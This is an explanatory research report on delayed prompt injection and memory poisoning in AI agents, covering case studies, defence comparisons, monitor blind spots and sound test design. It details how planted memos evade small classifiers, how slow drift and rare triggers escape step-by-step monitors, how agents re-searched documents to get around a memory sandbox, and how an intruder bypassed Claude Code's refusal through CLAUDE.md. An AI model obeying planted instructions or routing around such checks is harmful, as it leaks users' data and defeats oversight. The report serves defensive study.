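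A malicious code library can also plant such instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team built a library that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions for Codex to slow down the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. The reply is reasonable because such a library can already run code, but a developer may be less suspicious of a change that comes from their own agent.

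Criminals have also used persistent instruction files on their own agents. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* relays a Check Point report that an intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies put instructions in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file after Claude Code refused to help.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Judging by the cases above, attackers don't seem to be using delayed injections widely yet. This would make sense, because an attacker who can persuade a user to install a skill can steal passwords immediately with ordinary malware and has little reason to plant an instruction and wait.

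But few reports is not the same as few attacks. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact or instruction weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. Before the public learns of a delayed injection, the trigger has to occur and cause harm, the victim has to notice, someone has to trace the harm to the planted text, and someone has to publish the finding. If each step has a 50% chance given the one before (an invented figure), one victim leads to a report with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For n victims whose cases are independent, the probability of at least one report is

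P(report) = 1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)ⁿ.

This is about 48% with 10 victims and over 99% with 100. On these numbers, the lack of reports would be good evidence against a large campaign but poor evidence against a few targeted attacks.

The calculation overstates the chance of a report for some attacks. Few people would notice that an assistant had recommended a slightly worse product. If only one victim in 10,000 led to a report, a campaign against 1,000 people would go unreported about 90% of the time. The cases may also not be independent. If every planted instruction is set to trigger on the same date, even a large number of victims would have nothing to report before then.

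Tracing the harm is probably the hardest step. Habler told Help Net Security that untrusted data becomes very hard to trace once an agent has mixed it with trusted data, which he calls "trust laundering". An investigator may find only a memory entry that looks like the user's own preference, and the page it came from may have changed or disappeared by then.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers involved, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the interaction and became apparent only later. Ordinary attacks can also stay hidden. According to Forever, the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years, even though anyone could inspect the package in a public library.

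The known cases were also relatively easy to find. Microsoft could search for the 50 prompts because their text was in the links, and researchers could download the OpenClaw skills and read them. Neither method would find an instruction that an agent picked up from a web page and saved in one user's private memory. Security companies have a commercial reason to look for such cases and publish them, so their failure to find a confirmed victim is some evidence that there have been none, but mostly for the kinds of attack they can see.

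## Why do filters and monitors miss delayed injections?

Filters check text before the model receives it, and monitors check what the agent does. They miss delayed injections because most of them check one message, document or action at a time, and each can look harmless on its own. Detection is still possible. In one test, three leading models recognised a planted document every time, although smaller classifiers had always let it through.

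### What a check has to work with

Commercial safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma usually check the user's message. In the calendar example, that message is only a request to schedule a meeting, and by then the web page is no longer there to check.

A filter has a better chance of catching an injection while the agent is reading the page, or just before anything is saved to memory. But the planted text can read like an ordinary preference or company policy. *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session*, a trackr.live blog post, rejects searching new memory entries for phrases like "always" and "from now on". People use the same phrases to state genuine preferences, so the search would flag many of those too. It would also miss a false fact, such as a wrong bank account number, which needs none of these phrases.

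Gao (2026) found in *MemPoison* that checks on new entries admit records that seem harmless on their own but do damage when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger arrives. For example, one entry might give a new contact address for a supplier, and another might say that the supplier should get a copy of every contract. A filter that examines the entries separately would have little reason to reject either.

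*MemIncept* observes that effective injections are often visibly malicious and easy to detect, while harmless-looking ones often have less influence on the agent. A filter that catches only the obvious ones would therefore still be useful. But *MemIncept* also presents an attack meant to avoid this trade-off by combining several harmless-looking queries.

A filter could be stricter with text from strangers if that text were marked as theirs, but the source is easily lost when text becomes a memory. According to trackr.live, the memory systems Mem0 and Letta can store labels with each entry, but as of their 2025 releases neither automatically recorded whether a fact came from a tool result or from the user, so developers have to add that themselves. In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an injection gets into the long-term memory of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for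 running AI models, by altering the session summary that the system carries into later sessions. A filter that checks this summary is therefore checking text that the system itself wrote.

Defences can also miss an injection because of when the memory is saved. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a separate memory manager such as Mem0 runs after the conversation, so a defence can't intervene while the agent is reading. A developer could still check the manager's output before storing it, but by then the manager may have reworded the text and removed whatever made it look suspicious.

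Monitors also struggle because the evidence is split between two sessions. Conference slides from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, contrast an ordinary injection, whose text is in the prompt log, with a memory attack, whose text is hidden in memory that the agent trusts. In the calendar example, the first session's log shows that the agent read a web page and saved a note. The log from a week later shows a request, a memory lookup and an invitation with an extra guest. To connect the two, an investigator needs a record of when the agent wrote the memory entry and what it was reading at the time, but the trackr.live post says nobody logs memory writes. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and the user first schedules a meeting after 60, the first session's log is already gone.

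The harmful action may also be one that the user requested. In a follow-up test of three commercial models, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found that the agents never wrote to the attacker alone. They added the attacker's address to an email that the user had asked them to send. A monitor that only checks whether the user requested an email would miss this, so it has to check the recipients as well. Checking recipients may still fail if the attacker has planted a false fact, such as a wrong saved address for the user's accountant. The email then has the right number of recipients, and the monitor needs another source for the correct address.

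### Six defences against the same attack

*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, by Jun Wen Leong, tests defences at different points in the same system. The attacker places two documents in a store of company documents that the agent can search. One looks like an internal compliance memo and contains a request to copy all outgoing emails to an outside auditor's address. The other is a short configuration note that gives the same address, which actually belongs to the attacker.

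Each run has four sessions, with the conversation history wiped between them:

1. The user asks the agent to look up compliance rules in the document store and save any that it finds.
2. The user gives the agent an ordinary task.
3. The user gives it another.
4. The user asks it to review its stored policies and draft an email about the status of a project.

The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker in any of the sessions; drafting one isn't enough. The paper tested nine models with each of the six defences and with no defence, running each combination 40 times, which makes 9 × 7 × 40 = 2,520 runs with the attack. The other 2,520 of its 5,040 runs were controls with no hostile documents and only the final task, and none of them produced a leak.

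All nine models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Six belong to the Qwen family. All nine were selected because they had followed the planted instruction in an earlier screening, so their success rates don't represent models in general. The defences can still be compared, because the agent saved the instruction in every attacked run.

| Defence | What it does | Does it check the planted documents? | Attack success, all nine models | Attack success, seven models with repeatable results |
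|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | removes irrelevant parts of the user's message | no | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | checks the user's message for signs of an injection | no | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG Sanitiser | runs the same classifier on each document the agent retrieves | yes | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG LLM Judge | has a small language model judge each retrieved document | yes | 88.9% | 100% |
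| Prompt Hardening | adds four security rules to the agent's standing instructions | no | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox | removes the tool that recalls saved facts | no | 11.1% | 0% |

The 88.9% means that the attack succeeded in every run with eight of the models and in none with the ninth, QwQ-32B, which drafted emails to the attacker but didn't send them. The rate with no defence is slightly lower only because one run timed out. QwQ-32B and Qwen-3.5-122B behaved differently when retested in a fresh environment, so the last column is the better guide.

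The Minimiser and the Sanitiser failed because they check only what the user types, and the hostile text reached the agent through a document search. They made no changes in any of the planting sessions. A better classifier checking the same input would also have failed, because the user's message was harmless.

Prompt Hardening relies on rules rather than detection. One rule was never to send email to an address that the user hadn't given in the current session, which would have stopped the attack if the models had obeyed. All of the defense's apparent benefit came from Qwen-3.5-122B, one of the two models with unreliable results. Other models may follow such rules better. In a separate experiment, two OpenAI models were instructed not to act on any email policies from memory. GPT-5.1 leaked nothing in 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini emailed the attacker in all 50.

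### Why small classifiers passed the memo

The compliance memo reached both the RAG Sanitiser and the RAG LLM Judge in all 360 planting sessions, and neither ever removed it.

The RAG Sanitiser's classifier was trained on 48 examples from a set of only 60, half of them injections, and it classified the other 12 with 100% accuracy. That figure was misleading because the classifier always missed an injection written as a memo in formal regulatory language, which was unlike the injections in its training data. A developer who relied on the figure would have installed a filter that couldn't catch this attack.

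The judge was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. When it approved harmless documents, its output included sensible reasons, such as the absence of any instruction to override the system's rules. It labelled the memo harmless without any reason. A version with 7 billion parameters also failed to flag the memo in 120 judgments, and the attack succeeded in all 80 runs.

Three much more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged the memo and a harmless compliance document 50 times. They flagged the memo every time and never flagged the compliance document. The larger models identified the memo's instruction to send data outside the company, despite the official language around it.

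Capability is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the test doesn't isolate its effect. The judges had different prompts and output formats, and the small judge's software let a document through whenever an error occurred. The evidence for the large models is narrow, because all 50 attack trials used the same memo and the harmless trials drew on only ten documents. The large models didn't judge the configuration note, which also asked the agent to save the attacker's address, and they weren't tested as part of a running agent, so it isn't known whether blocking the memo alone would have stopped the attack.

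Using a large model to check every document would also add delay and cost, so developers have a reason to choose a small classifier. An attacker can exploit that choice by writing the injection in the style of a company policy.

### When the agent can't recall what it saved

The Memory Sandbox removes the agent's tool for recalling saved facts rather than trying to recognise the attack. The agent can list the names of its memories but can't read their contents. The attack's success rate fell to zero for eight of the nine models.

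Some of this protection was accidental. When two of the models couldn't read the saved rule, they invented rules that happened to contain harmless addresses and followed those when sending the email. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, stopped in the final session of all 40 attacked runs without trying to send the email. The paper reports no loss of performance in the runs without an attack, but those runs didn't require the agent to remember anything, and an assistant's memory is much less useful if the assistant can't read it.

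The ninth model, QwQ-32B, went from never emailing the attacker to doing so in all 40 runs. It couldn't recall the rule, so it searched the document store again, found the memo and followed it. This result didn't recur in a repeat of the test, but other models got around the defence in the same way. On Amazon Bedrock with recall removed, Mistral Large 3 emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. Mistral Large 3 took the name of the saved fact from the list and searched the document store for it. GPT-OSS-120B read the memo again during an ordinary task before the final session and emailed the attacker then.

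To confirm that the document store was responsible, the paper removed different tools from two OpenAI models in the final session:

| Tools in the final session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and document search both available | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Recall removed | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| Recall available but returning no saved value | 0 of 85 | 0 of 210 |
| Recall and document search both removed | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |

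When the recall tool was missing, every successful attack involved a new search of the document store. When the search tool was missing too, the attack never succeeded. In the third row, the recall tool was present but returned nothing, and neither model searched the documents. The attack never succeeded against GPT-5.1 in this case, whereas the absence of the recall tool seems to have prompted it to look elsewhere.

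A bug in the memory tool led an earlier version of the paper to conclude that removing recall made the attack more successful. The bug discarded the attacker's instruction, which made the undefended agents look safe. After the bug was fixed, those agents leaked every time. The runs with recall removed predate the fix, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the record of tool calls still supports the explanation of how GPT-5.1 got around the defence.

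This way around the defence works only if the agent can reach the hostile document again. Leong's document store made that very easy, because it held three documents, two of them hostile, and almost every search returned all three. An agent that had read the instruction on a web page weeks earlier would have to find the page again. Removing recall might therefore work better when the agent sees the hostile document only once than it did in these tests.

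The paper also tested a less drastic defense on three models. It left recall available but removed from the tool's output any instructions about where to send email and any email address the user hadn't just supplied. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. But the filter recognized addresses by their format, so an attacker could disguise one to get it through. It also left the results of document searches unchanged.

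### Attacks that appear only over several steps

A monitor could follow the agent across sessions instead of judging each step separately. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary studied what step-by-step checks miss, using the 2,614 simulated attacks that Homeland Security Newswire describes. Their study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

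The researcher's account, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. All four target the agent's memory, so "backdoor" here doesn't mean a change to the model's weights. Of the four, backdoor triggering and slow drift could escape checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

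These two types would defeat such a check in different ways. An agent with a backdoor may do nothing wrong at any step before the trigger occurs. With slow drift, the agent's behaviour changes a little at a time. A monitor might give each session a risk score and raise an alarm if the score rises by more than 10 points between sessions. An agent whose score rises by 2 points a session would be 40 points higher after 20 sessions without setting off the alarm. A monitor that compared each session with the first would raise the alarm by the sixth increase, but it might also flag a user whose own habits had changed.

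Looking for a steady rise in worrying behaviour can also miss attacks. In some of the simulated attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying and then less so before the attack developed. A security team that saw the improvement might reasonably close the case too early.

The study suggests that single-step checks have a blind spot. But the two articles don't give the share of attacks that each kind of check missed, so they don't show how large the blind spot is or how much a monitor would gain from following the whole sequence. According to the Russian report, the attacks were simulated and can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

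An agent's sequence of actions can also reveal an attack. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that get email instructions from memory by calling a visible tool. In every successful attack, the agent had to call the memory tool before the email tool, so a monitor could look for that order without interpreting any text.

This check would be easy to run, but its usefulness depends heavily on how the agent works. HERMES loads its memory automatically, so the log would contain no memory call. In the Memory Sandbox tests, Mistral Large 3 emailed the attacker without calling the recall tool. Harmless tasks can also produce the same two calls, such as when an agent looks up a colleague's saved address and then writes to them. A monitor would produce fewer false alarms if it also checked whether the recalled memory had supplied a recipient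 whom the user hadn't mentioned.

### Too many false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of poisoned memory entries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one new entry in 100,000 is poisoned. (All three numbers are invented.) The probability that a flagged entry is really poisoned is

P(poisoned | flagged) = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)],

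where d is the share of poisoned entries that the detector catches, f is the share of harmless entries that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all entries that are poisoned.

If 100 of 10 million new entries are poisoned, the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 clean entries, which is 99,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are real, or about one in 1,000. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all, and after hundreds of false alarms in a row might well dismiss a real one.

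For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries. The tests with large models as judges are far too small to show whether the models could achieve a rate that low. A judge that makes no mistakes in 50 independent trials could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 6%.

The usual measure of a detector's performance, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), can hide this problem. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always scoring attacks higher gives 1. Researchers use AUROC for text classifiers and for activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of an attack from the numbers a model computes while processing text.

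A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss many attacks at an acceptable false alarm rate. If the scores for attacks and for harmless entries form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches only half of the attacks when it is set to flag 1% of harmless entries. With one poisoned entry in 100,000, about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. Curves with different shapes could give a better or worse result for the same AUROC, so anyone choosing a detector needs to know how it performs at the false alarm rate they intend to use.

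Attackers can also change their text in response to a detector. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the planting of false memories but were unreliable across models and against attacks adapted to them. Attackers could adapt in the way the researchers developed their own attack, using one language model to generate wordings and another to review the failures and suggest possible causes, such as the assistant treating the text as untrusted. A detector may therefore score higher on a fixed set of attacks than against someone who keeps revising them.

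Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If two detectors had the rates in the first example and their errors were independent, they would jointly flag 98% of poisoned entries and only 0.01% of harmless ones. About 9% of alarms raised only when both agree would be real, which is much more manageable. But two detectors that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

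The harm from false alarms also depends on how the system responds to them. If the software discards every flagged entry without human review, the detector in the first example stops 99% of the attacks and loses one harmless memory in 100. That could be worthwhile for an assistant that remembers shopping preferences. But the lost memories probably wouldn't be random, because a detector that looks for planted rules is most likely to discard standing instructions that users gave on purpose, such as always copying a colleague into emails about a project.

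## Why can a security test pass a vulnerable agent?

A security test can pass a vulnerable agent if the test ends before the attack does any harm. Suppose a tester gives an agent the web page with the calendar rule and asks a question about the page. The agent answers correctly, saves the rule and invites nobody. If the test ends there, the tester records a failed attack, but the rule is now in the agent's memory and the next request to schedule a meeting may trigger it.

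By definition, a delayed injection does no harm in the interaction in which the agent reads it, so a test that covers only that interaction can't distinguish an agent that ignored the text from one that stored it.

### What the best-known benchmarks test

InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench are widely cited benchmarks for prompt injection. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes AgentDojo's 629 security cases as ones in which a tool returns hostile text partway through a task. AgentDojo measures how often the attack succeeds and how much the agent's ordinary work suffers, but it has no method for following the text into another session. Xie and colleagues write that InjecAgent has the same limitation and that Agent Security Bench also tests mostly within one session.

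Agent Security Bench includes a memory-poisoning attack, but according to *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, none of the three benchmarks separately scores whether the agent saved the text, what it kept and what it did in a later session. AgentPoison, an earlier attack, inserts hostile records directly into an agent's memory, so it can't test whether the agent would have saved them itself.

These descriptions cover the versions published in 2024 and 2025, and the benchmarks' maintainers could add longer tests. A good score on a single-session version is useful evidence that an agent resists immediate injections, but little evidence that it resists delayed ones.

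### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong tested 29 endpoints from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the compliance memo and the four sessions used in the comparison of defences. An endpoint is a model that a company serves under a particular name. Leong did 10 runs on each endpoint and added 30 more for four that had stored the attacker's address without leaking anything.

Each run produced three results: whether the agent called the tool for saving a fact, whether the attacker's address was in memory after the first session, and whether the agent ever emailed that address. Here are eight of the endpoints:

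| Endpoint | Runs | Called the save tool | Attacker's address in memory | Emailed the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 40 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 29 endpoints, seven leaked in at least nine of ten runs, eleven leaked less often and eleven never leaked. Counting only the leaks would give the last six models in the table the same score, although GPT-5.4 had the attacker's address in memory every time and Opus 4.5 never did.

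Counting calls to the save tool would also mislead a tester, because GPT-5.6 Luna called the tool in every run but never stored the address. Opus 4.8 stored it four times, always as part of a security warning. A tester has to read the memory entry to know whether it is dangerous.

Claude Opus 5 also saved nothing and leaked nothing, but only because a content filter ended every session in which the model retrieved a document. These sessions ended before the model could either save or ignore the instruction, so the result is not evidence that it resists the attack.

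### Why three models only looked safe

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, even though the attacker's address was usually in their memory. But the final request was only for a draft of a project status email and included no news about the project. GPT-5.4 and Haiku sent no email in their combined 80 runs, and Sol sent one, to the legitimate recipient.

The chance of a leak is

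P(leak) = P(email sent) × P(attacker included | email sent).

If the agent sends no email, P(leak) is zero regardless of the second factor. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of rejecting the attacker's rule. In 39 of 40 runs, its final answer included the address as part of a rule that applied. In most runs, it also wrote a template and a note that the project updates were missing.

Leong then changed the final request to include three project updates and ask the agent to send the email. The results were very different:

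| Endpoint | Sent any email when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked for a draft | Sent any email when asked to send | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Running the original test more times would not have revealed the problem. A tester could have asked GPT-5.4 for 400 drafts and still seen no leaks, because a request for a draft gave it little reason to send anything.

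More runs did reveal the leak in GPT-5.5, which leaked in none of the first 10 runs and in 8 of the next 30. If its true leak rate was 20%, a 10-run test would miss the leak about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Leaks also varied with the wording saved in memory. For Sol and Haiku, the agent leaked in 11 of the 17 runs in which it had saved a plain instruction to forward email. It leaked in none of the other 23, in which it had saved a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing containing the address. This suggests that a cautious note protects the agent later, but the wording wasn't assigned at random, so something else about a run could have led to both the caution and the lack of a leak.

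The follow-up changed both the project updates and the request to send, so it can't show which made the difference. Leong also wrote the new request after seeing the first results and tried only one version. These limits matter for estimating how often each model leaks, but 20 leaks in 20 runs are enough to show that GPT-5.4's earlier result of zero leaks didn't mean it was resistant.

### False all-clears caused by the test itself

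An earlier version of the test had a simpler fault, an empty document store. The agents searched it for compliance rules, found nothing and had no attack to resist. Leong ran 21 commercial models 10 times each on this version and found no leaks in 210 runs, which made these models seem much safer than the open-weight ones.

Three Gemini models had looked resistant in this test, but with the hostile documents in the store, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in one of ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in five and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in all ten.

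The size of the original test made its result look more reliable than it was. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, a common estimate of its highest plausible rate is 3/n, which is 1.4% for 210 runs. This estimate accounts only for chance, not for a missing document, so a thousand more runs with an empty store would only have made it look more precise.

The bug that discarded the attacker's instruction had a similar effect. GPT-5.1 leaked in 10 of 10 runs after Leong fixed the bug, and in none of 10 when Leong put it back on the same day. With the bug in place, the model had no useful instruction to recall.

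Small details of the tools can also stop an attack by accident. In an early version of the test, the tool that saved a draft returned the message "Task complete", and some models stopped there without sending the email. Leong changed the message to ask the agent to send the draft. This removed the accidental obstacle but may have made the attack too easy, because the user had asked only for a draft and a real email program might not encourage the agent to send it.

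A different experiment placed the attacker's rule directly in the model's standing instructions and allowed each model only one response. Gemini 2.5 Flash used its response to check its memory and could not then send an email, so its leak rate was 0%. When the software returned the result of the memory check and let the model continue, the leak rate was 100%.

### Failed attacks that remain in memory

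Even a test that continues to a later request can stop too soon. In Li and colleagues' tests of instructions planted in memory, agents wrote to memory but did not carry out the attack in 587 of 1,134 runs (51.8%). These runs count as failed attacks, although the hostile text may still be in memory.

The measure records only that the agent called the tool for updating memory, so not every case it counts is a poisoned memory. An agent can call such a tool and save something harmless, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

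To test whether the saved text could still cause harm, Li and colleagues sent another trigger in a new session, using two Qwen models. They did this only for runs in which the agent had saved the text and the first trigger had failed, and they added no new hostile text. For instructions planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the share of successful writes that led to harm rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

Some increase is inevitable, since the second figure includes all the earlier successes. If each trigger had an independent 41.0% chance of working, the share after two triggers would be

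1 − (1 − 0.410)² ≈ 65%.

The next table makes the same comparison for other cases.

| Model and type of attack | After the first trigger | After another in a new session | Expected from two independent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, instruction in memory | 41.0% | 85.6% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, false fact in memory | 60.7% | 94.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, instruction in a skill | 27.2% | 28.6% | 47% |
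| Qwen3.5-Flash, instruction in memory | 8.5% | 18.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, false fact in memory | 27.6% | 57.1% | 48% |

In every memory case, the second trigger raised the rate by at least as much as expected from repetition alone. The new session may have made the attack easier, perhaps because the memory entry no longer appeared alongside the page it came from. For instructions in skills, repeating the trigger hardly raised the rate, which suggests that mostly the same cases kept failing.

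The percentages apply only to runs in which the agent saved the planted instruction. Qwen3.5-Plus saved it in 85.8% of runs, so the attack eventually succeeded in about 73% of all runs (0.858 × 0.856), compared with about 35% after the first trigger alone.

### What a sound test records

The earlier formula for P(harm) started with the chance that the agent would write the text to memory, but a test also has to confirm that the agent read the text. If any step has zero probability under the test's conditions, the attack will never succeed, and a tester who records only the final outcome can't tell which step stopped it.

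| What to record | How to check it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Find the planted text in the log of what the model read | Testing an agent that never met the attack |
| Write | Compare the memory before and after the session | Ending the test while hostile text is in memory |
| Stored wording | Read the new entries | Counting a warning as a hostile instruction |
| Recall | Log which entries the later session loads | Mistaking a failed memory search for a refusal |
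| Action | Check the recipients and contents of everything the agent sends | Treating a run with no email as a safe one |
| Several triggers | Send different requests in new sessions, starting from the same memory | Relying on a request that can't cause the harm |
| Clean baseline | Repeat every session with a harmless document | Blaming the attack for something the agent does anyway |

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark of 486 cases that records several of these steps. They detect writes by comparing the stored data before and after a session and checking calls to the tools that change it. They trace which stored text the next session loads, then check the agent's answer and tool calls for the attacker's goal. Two models in their simulated online shop had fairly similar overall results for different reasons:

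| Model | Stored the text | Loaded it later, if stored | Acted on it, if loaded | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

Llama stored the text almost every time, even though it looks slightly safer by the final figure alone. Its owner could make the agent more dangerous by switching to a model that follows stored text more faithfully. GLM-5.1 rarely stored the text but always acted on it once it was loaded, so preventing the write would help GLM-5.1 most.

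A sound test should also remove the original hostile content before the later session. Otherwise the agent may read it again, as some did in the Memory Sandbox tests, and the tester can't tell whether memory caused the harm. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the agent has retained the instruction, removes its source and starts a new session with an ordinary task. The new request mentions neither the attacker's chosen value nor the stored rule.

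In one example, an imported note contains a rule that expense summaries should name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The agent later writes a complete summary that names the wrong company. In 55.71% of eligible runs, averaged over four combinations of agent and model, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and did nothing that looked abnormal. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task would therefore miss these attacks.

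The figure applies only after the agent has retained the instruction. The first task also asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so the agent is more likely to retain the instruction than if the user had only asked for a summary.

### A worked test of an email agent

Suppose a company tests an agent that reads documents, remembers its user's preferences and sends email. The tester edits a supplier's document to include an instruction to send copies of future invoices to an outside address that the tester controls. The test uses 100 fresh copies of the agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

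In the first session, the user asks for a summary of the document. The logs show that 95 agents read the planted text and five failed to open the document. Seventy agents save something to memory. The tester reads these entries and finds the instruction in 50, a warning about it in 12 and harmless details, such as the supplier's phone number, in eight.

The tester saves a copy of each agent's memory, deletes the document and discards the conversation. Every later request starts in a new session from the saved copy, so one trigger can't change the memory used to test another.

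| Later request | Agents that recalled the instruction | Agents that sent an email | Agents that emailed the tester's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an invoice email | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a colleague a lunch invitation | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Send a client an invoice | 45 | 98 | 30 |

A test that ended after the summary would have passed all 100 agents. A test that ended after the request for a draft would also have passed them all, because no agent sent anything. The lunch invitation produced 100 emails, but only five agents had recalled the instruction, so the result shows little about how agents respond to that instruction. The invoice request caused a leak from 30 agents, or two-thirds of those that recalled the instruction.

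For the baseline, the tester repeats all the sessions with a harmless version of the supplier's document. If 98 agents send the invoice and none copies it to the outside address, the agents can do the job and don't send copies there by chance. Leong's controls for the defence comparison skipped the earlier sessions, so they could show that agents don't leak spontaneously, but not how reading and saving a harmless policy affects them.

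The tester should also include a model already known to leak. If that model sends nothing to the outside address, the test is probably faulty. In the follow-up to the draft test, that model was GPT-5.1, which leaked in all 20 runs.

How the tester defines a leak can also change the result. In Leong's test with the rule in the standing instructions, a search for the attacker's address anywhere in an email flagged 548 runs. In 46 of them, the address appeared only as a "CC" line in the message text, which would not have sent the email to the attacker. A very strict definition can hide problems. In one set of Li and colleagues' privacy cases, where instructions were planted in memory, the agent completed an outgoing action, usually an email, in 50.9% of runs, but only 28.8% met every condition for a successful attack. If the tester saves the emails, someone can review the runs that count as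 leaks under a loose definition but not a strict one.

After the test, the company needs to clean all 50 memories that contain the instruction, including the 20 that caused no leak. Deleting one entry from each may not be enough, because four of the nine open-weight models in Leong's defence comparison saved the hostile material under more than one name in nearly every undefended run. One of them stored the attacker's address separately from the rule about forwarding email, so deleting only the rule would leave the address in memory.

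### Nobody can try every trigger

The tester in this example knew that the instruction concerned invoices. A real attacker can choose any condition and doesn't reveal it. If a trigger matches a share q of the user's requests, the chance that a test of n typical requests never sets it off is

P(missed) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

A rule about scheduling meetings might match one request in 20. A test of 100 requests would then miss it less than 1% of the time. If a rule matches only one request in 10,000, the same test would miss it 99% of the time, and the tester would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it. A user who makes 20 requests a day would still have about a 52% chance of triggering it within a year.

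Attackers can make a trigger rarer by combining conditions. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Plus with instructions in its conversation history that were meant to take effect only when a request contained two cues, such as a system refresh and an onboarding checklist. The instructions worked in 78% of runs with both cues. If each cue had 100 possibilities, a tester might have to try up to 10,000 combinations to find the one the attacker chose.

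Checking the memory after the first session avoids some of this problem, because a tester can find the stored instruction without knowing what would trigger it. An ordinary filter has to recognise an unknown attack, but the tester wrote the planted text and can search the memory for a distinctive address or product number from it. However, a clean memory after one test doesn't mean the agent would reject the next document, or even the same one under other conditions. In an experiment that covered only the first session, Leong found that GPT-4o never saved the attacker's rule when it looked like a compliance memo and always saved it when it looked like a technical specification. In the 29-endpoint test, which used a different request and tool description, GPT-4o stored the attacker's address in all 10 runs with the compliance memo.

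## How do threat taxonomies classify delayed injections, and where do they disagree?

Most threat taxonomies have no category for delayed injections. Some classify an attack by how the attacker's text reaches the agent, while others classify it by where the agent stores the text, when the text takes effect, or what damage it does. One attack can therefore have a different label in each taxonomy, or several labels in the same one. Researchers also disagree about whether delayed injection is a separate class of attack, an attribute that any injection can have, or a stage in a longer attack.

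### What "triggered" means in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS organises attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate goal) and technique (how they pursue it). Prompt injection is a technique, which the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) divides into direct, indirect and triggered injection. In a triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), "a user action or event that occurs within the victim's environment" sets off the attack.

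An attack can fit two of these three types, because "direct" and "indirect" describe how the text arrives, while "triggered" describes when it takes effect. The calendar rule is indirect because the agent read it on a web page, and triggered because it takes effect when the user schedules a meeting.

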